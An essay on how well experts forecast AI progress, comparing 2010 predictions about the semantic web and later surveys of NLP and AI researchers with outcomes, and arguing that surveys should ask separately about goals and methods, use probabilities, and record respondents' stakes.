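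The survey combined a question about a method with a question about a goal. The method was to have publishers adopt the semantic web's standards. The goal was software that could use what web pages say, and by 2026 software had reached much of that goal by reading ordinary text. Someone in 2010 could have expected either, both or neither, so the printed comments fall into four groups:

| | Machines will handle ordinary text | Machines won't, or the comment doesn't say |
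|---|---|---|
| **The standards will spread** | Luciw | Townsend, Trogdon |
| **The standards won't spread as planned** | Eisen, Córcoles, Lewis, Bruns | Grudin, Dede, Warren |

William Luciw, a technology executive, expected people to ask for the "best flight to London" in plain words and get certifiably correct answers from a global graph of triples. People now ask questions this way, but a language model usually writes the answer, and nobody certifies that it is correct.

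Anthony Townsend of the Institute for the Future thought most data would come with rich metadata by 2020, because leaving it out of a new database would be stupid. Bryan Trogdon, president of First Semantic, predicted a "world wide database" that would create new industries. Both were too optimistic about publishers' willingness to supply structured data, and neither discussed whether software might become able to interpret ordinary text.

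Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher, called the semantic web the latest in a long line of futile AI efforts and didn't expect to see it by 2030. Chris Dede, a Harvard professor of learning technologies, saw no reason to expect breakthroughs in the next decade on AI problems that had resisted research for decades. The activist Jim Warren doubted that software could ever extract much meaning automatically. All three were right that the semantic web would fall short, but their reason, that AI would not progress enough, stopped being true. The Transformer appeared in 2017, within the decade Dede was discussing.

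Their mistake was understandable. They used AI's record of broken promises as their reference class, and it was a long one in 2010. A narrower class would have supported the opposite prediction, because statistical methods already worked well in speech recognition and translation, as Halevy and colleagues had pointed out in 2009.

The survey's deadline also makes the pessimists look more accurate than a later one would. At the end of 2020, a judge might have said Dede was right about what ordinary users had, because ChatGPT was still two years away.

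A few respondents described the approach that later prevailed. Hal Eisen, an engineering manager at the search engine Ask.com, thought AI would achieve many, if not all, of the semantic web's goals, but that the semantic web was the wrong mechanism. César Córcoles, a professor in Barcelona, expected meaning to come more from data mining and other statistical techniques. Cameron Lewis, a programme manager at Arizona's health department, thought the "semantics" would end up in applications that learned to read text, not in the language of the web itself. The media scholar Axel Bruns predicted that Google's brute processing power would beat orderly ontologies, although he also expected much of the raw material to be tags that users had added.

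These four may not have voted the same way, since two people with nearly the same forecast could have voted on opposite sides. Eisen rejected the semantic web as a mechanism, while Lewis wrote that it would arrive by 2020 "in a modified and evolved form".

### How much the comments can show

Anderson and Rainie printed about 80 comments, fewer than one for every eleven respondents, and grouped them under their own headings, so we can't tell from them how common any of the four views was. Peter Norvig, who had co-written the case for learning from raw text, responded to the survey, but the survey report includes no comment from him on this question.

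Picking out the good forecasts in hindsight introduces a second selection effect. If 80 people had each chosen one of the four combinations at random, about 20 would have been right. Finding four good forecasts among the comments is therefore no evidence that Eisen or Lewis had special skill, or that a forecaster could have identified them in 2010.

The comments are more informative about reasons. Several respondents raised objections similar to Doctorow's and Shirky's, and these have held up well. Peng Hwa Ang, a dean in Singapore, wrote that the plan asked too much work of website owners. Chris DiBona of Google thought ontologies were possible within restricted communities but never across the whole web. Ethan Zuckerman of Harvard said most content would lack structured metadata unless tools added it automatically, as plug-ins later did for simple labels. These respondents were describing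 what people would have to do and why they wouldn't bother, which they could have learned from watching earlier metadata projects. Dede and Warren were instead predicting what research would discover, and long experience of its failures didn't help them much.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

Readers might expect specialists to do better on a question within their own field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how to get computers to handle human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. The results cover 327 people, about 5% of those who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

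Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what share of the others would agree. One statement was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed on average that 47% would agree, but 17% did. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement.

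Half of the respondents thought that explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for some important problems. 51% said the same of strong assumptions designed in by experts, such as symbolic systems. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had already argued the opposite in a 2018 lecture that Fortune (2026) quotes. He said it worked "much better to have a system that has no linguistic knowledge whatsoever", then corrected himself, saying that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge but that people didn't put it there.

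Hinton looks right so far, because the models that now read the clinic's page learned from text, without a hand-built grammar. But the other 83% weren't necessarily wrong about scaling. The statement covers "any" important problem and the rest of the century, so expecting one problem that scaling can't solve is enough reason to reject it. Since 2022, developers have also added methods such as reinforcement learning that trains models to reason, and people can disagree about whether that counts as scaling an established technique.

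The gap between 17% and 47% is more useful because it shows that active researchers who read each other's papers and met at conferences still misjudged opinion in their own field by 30 percentage points. An outsider who inferred the consensus from talks and social media would probably have done no better. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, 20.9 points, while those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, 18.5. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to trust people more when they sound sure.

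Silence from experts and institutions can also mislead. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews explains that he had doubted warnings about AI partly because mainstream scientists, banks and insurers weren't reacting to them. He now thinks these groups were worse at prediction than he had assumed, or had less reason to attempt it.

### What the AAAI survey measured

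The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. For a report on the future of AI research, AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

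Respondents also estimated the minimum percentage of symbolic techniques a system would need to reason at a human level. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarised this as most members wanting a heavy dose of older AI.

That summary rests on fewer people than it seems to. Respondents could skip topics, and only slightly over 55% answered the questions about reasoning, or roughly 260 people, so 61.8% is about 160. Of those who answered, 79% said reasoning was relevant to their own research, so people who work on symbolic methods were probably overrepresented. Only about 31% of respondents answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, so the 76% may also be a share of far fewer than 475 people.

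The meaning of "50% symbolic" is also unclear. When a language model finds a proof and Lean's kernel checks it, the symbolic part is a small program compared with the model's billions of learned parameters. But it performs one of the two steps, and the result is much less trustworthy without it. So two researchers who expect this same system could answer 5% and 50%.

Events since then count against the prediction, at least in mathematics. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, mostly by using learned models to find the solutions.

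Experts still doubt scaling. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) wrote in November that the latest edition of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI concludes that scaling is hitting limits. Part of this disagreement may be over what "scaling" means. In 2022 it mostly meant training larger models on more text. People now also use it for more reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer and larger teams of agents. A researcher can think the original kind is reaching its limits and still expect rapid progress from the others. The AAAI question didn't distinguish between them.

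### Forecasts of dates and amounts

Forecasts of when AI will reach a given level have a longer history. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 how likely machines were to reach a high level of intelligence by various dates. The question did not specify a method, so Eisen and Lewis could have given the same answer.

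Later surveys show how unstable such dates are. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, fourteen months after a smaller survey with mostly the same questions. In between, the expected time to human-level performance dropped by one to five decades, depending on the question. Researchers also gave very different answers about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor", although the two are closely related. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of framing effect among the documented weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the possibility that optimists about the field are more likely to respond.

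Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of shorter-term forecasts, including his own, with what happened.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
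| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

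The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone who expected what they promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done pretty well.

He gives two reasons for his own misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he measured benchmark gains in percentage points instead of ratios. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the equivalent rise from 10% is to 20%, not 12%.

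The six failures in the table all depend on the same acceleration, so they are closer to one large failure than to six separate ones. Todd also chose which forecasts to score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives a milder picture of forecasts for one year's benchmarks. The one clear exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

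Some forecasters instead overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace on measurable quantities, and they later raised that estimate to about 75%. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

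Experts sometimes underestimate what a laboratory can achieve alone and overestimate how quickly everyone else will change, but AI adoption doesn't fit this pattern. In the 2010 survey, 41% were too hopeful about publishers, while Dede and others were too gloomy about research. The education researcher Stephen Downes also told Vogels and colleagues that he was surprised by how slowly organisations had changed. AI-assisted work and AI revenue, however, both grew faster than most people expected. Chatbots may have spread so much more easily than markup because using one doesn't require anyone else's cooperation.

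### Ask about the goal and the method separately

An expert who rejects one method has said little about the goal. The chance of reaching the goal is the sum over every path that might get there first:

```
P(goal)  =  P(by method A)  +  P(by method B)  +  ...  +  P(by a method nobody has named)
```

Suppose that in 2010 an expert gave triples a 10% chance of making Lucy's errand possible by 2025, learned models 25%, and something unforeseen 10%. Together, these give the errand a 45% chance. If a survey asked only about triples, the same expert would answer 10%, and readers might well conclude that agents capable of the errand had only a 10% chance of arriving by 2025.

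Michael and colleagues came close to asking both questions, and their results show that reporting either answer alone would have misrepresented the respondents. While 17% thought scaling would be enough, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. At least a third of the respondents (51% minus 17%) must therefore have accepted that a model could understand language but denied that scaling would solve everything.

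Like the expert's answer about triples, the AAAI figure of 76% is evidence about one family of methods. How much it should lower an estimate of the chance of AGI depends on what the same people expected from all the other methods.

Separate questions would have made the 2010 survey clearer, but they wouldn't have made everyone right. Dede would presumably have answered no to both.

### Ask for probabilities

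The vote doesn't show how confident respondents were. If all 895 had thought the semantic web had a 55% chance of falling short, the vote would have been unanimous. If half had been certain it would fail and half certain it would succeed, the vote would have been tied. The actual split of 47% to 41% could have come from many different sets of beliefs.

With a probability, a forecaster can be partly right, and others can measure by how much. The usual measure is the Brier score:

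```
score  =  (probability − outcome)²        outcome is 1 if it happened, 0 if not
```

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. If so, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), is 0.16 for a forecast of 60%, 0.04 for 81% and 0.49 for 30%. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

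The median looks respectable by this measure, but 2040 was a generous deadline. If the 60% is spread evenly, with the same risk in each of the 15 years, the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 was only about

```
1 − 0.4^(2/15)  =  12%
```

Todd had given 7% for that date, which would score 0.86. Asking for probabilities did not prevent the error, but it let Todd see how large it was, and he says his forecasts improved after he corrected for it at the end of 2025. People who voted for the wrong statement in 2010 could not learn much from their mistake.

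About half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half came from each expert's own uncertainty. A different choice of experts could easily have produced a different consensus. The median alone doesn't show this variation, so the 60% should be quoted with the 30% and the 81%.

### Record who would lose if wrong

None of these surveys broke down its results by what respondents stood to gain or lose, so the evidence for this rule is thin. The obvious version of the rule is to distrust anyone with a financial interest, and its record is mixed. Trogdon, who ran a semantic web company, wrongly predicted that the technology would triumph. But the leaders of AI companies, who have far more money at stake, predicted more accurately than the superforecasters, who had no obvious stake.

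Critics also have stakes, including their reputations and audiences. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* scores the predictions of a widely cited critic of AI. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose by 22% in 2025. Luu also lists his own investments so that readers can judge his bias. Academics who have spent years on symbolic methods also stand to lose if learned models turn out to be enough. A survey could ask what respondents' work or savings depend on and report the results separately for each group.

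Such a record is most useful when someone predicts what they would rather not see. In 2010 Roarke Lynch, who ran an internet safety programme, wrote that he loved the semantic web but thought it would cost far too much to build. He expected it to find practical uses only within formalised systems such as Wikipedia. He was close to right, but Freeman, who voted for what he hoped would happen, was not. These are only two people, chosen in hindsight, but they suggest that in a survey about agent protocols, a low probability for MCP deserves more weight when it comes from people who sell MCP servers than when it comes from a rival. The survey should include separate questions on whether agents like Lucy's will routinely book with unfamiliar clinics by 2030 and whether they will do so through MCP.
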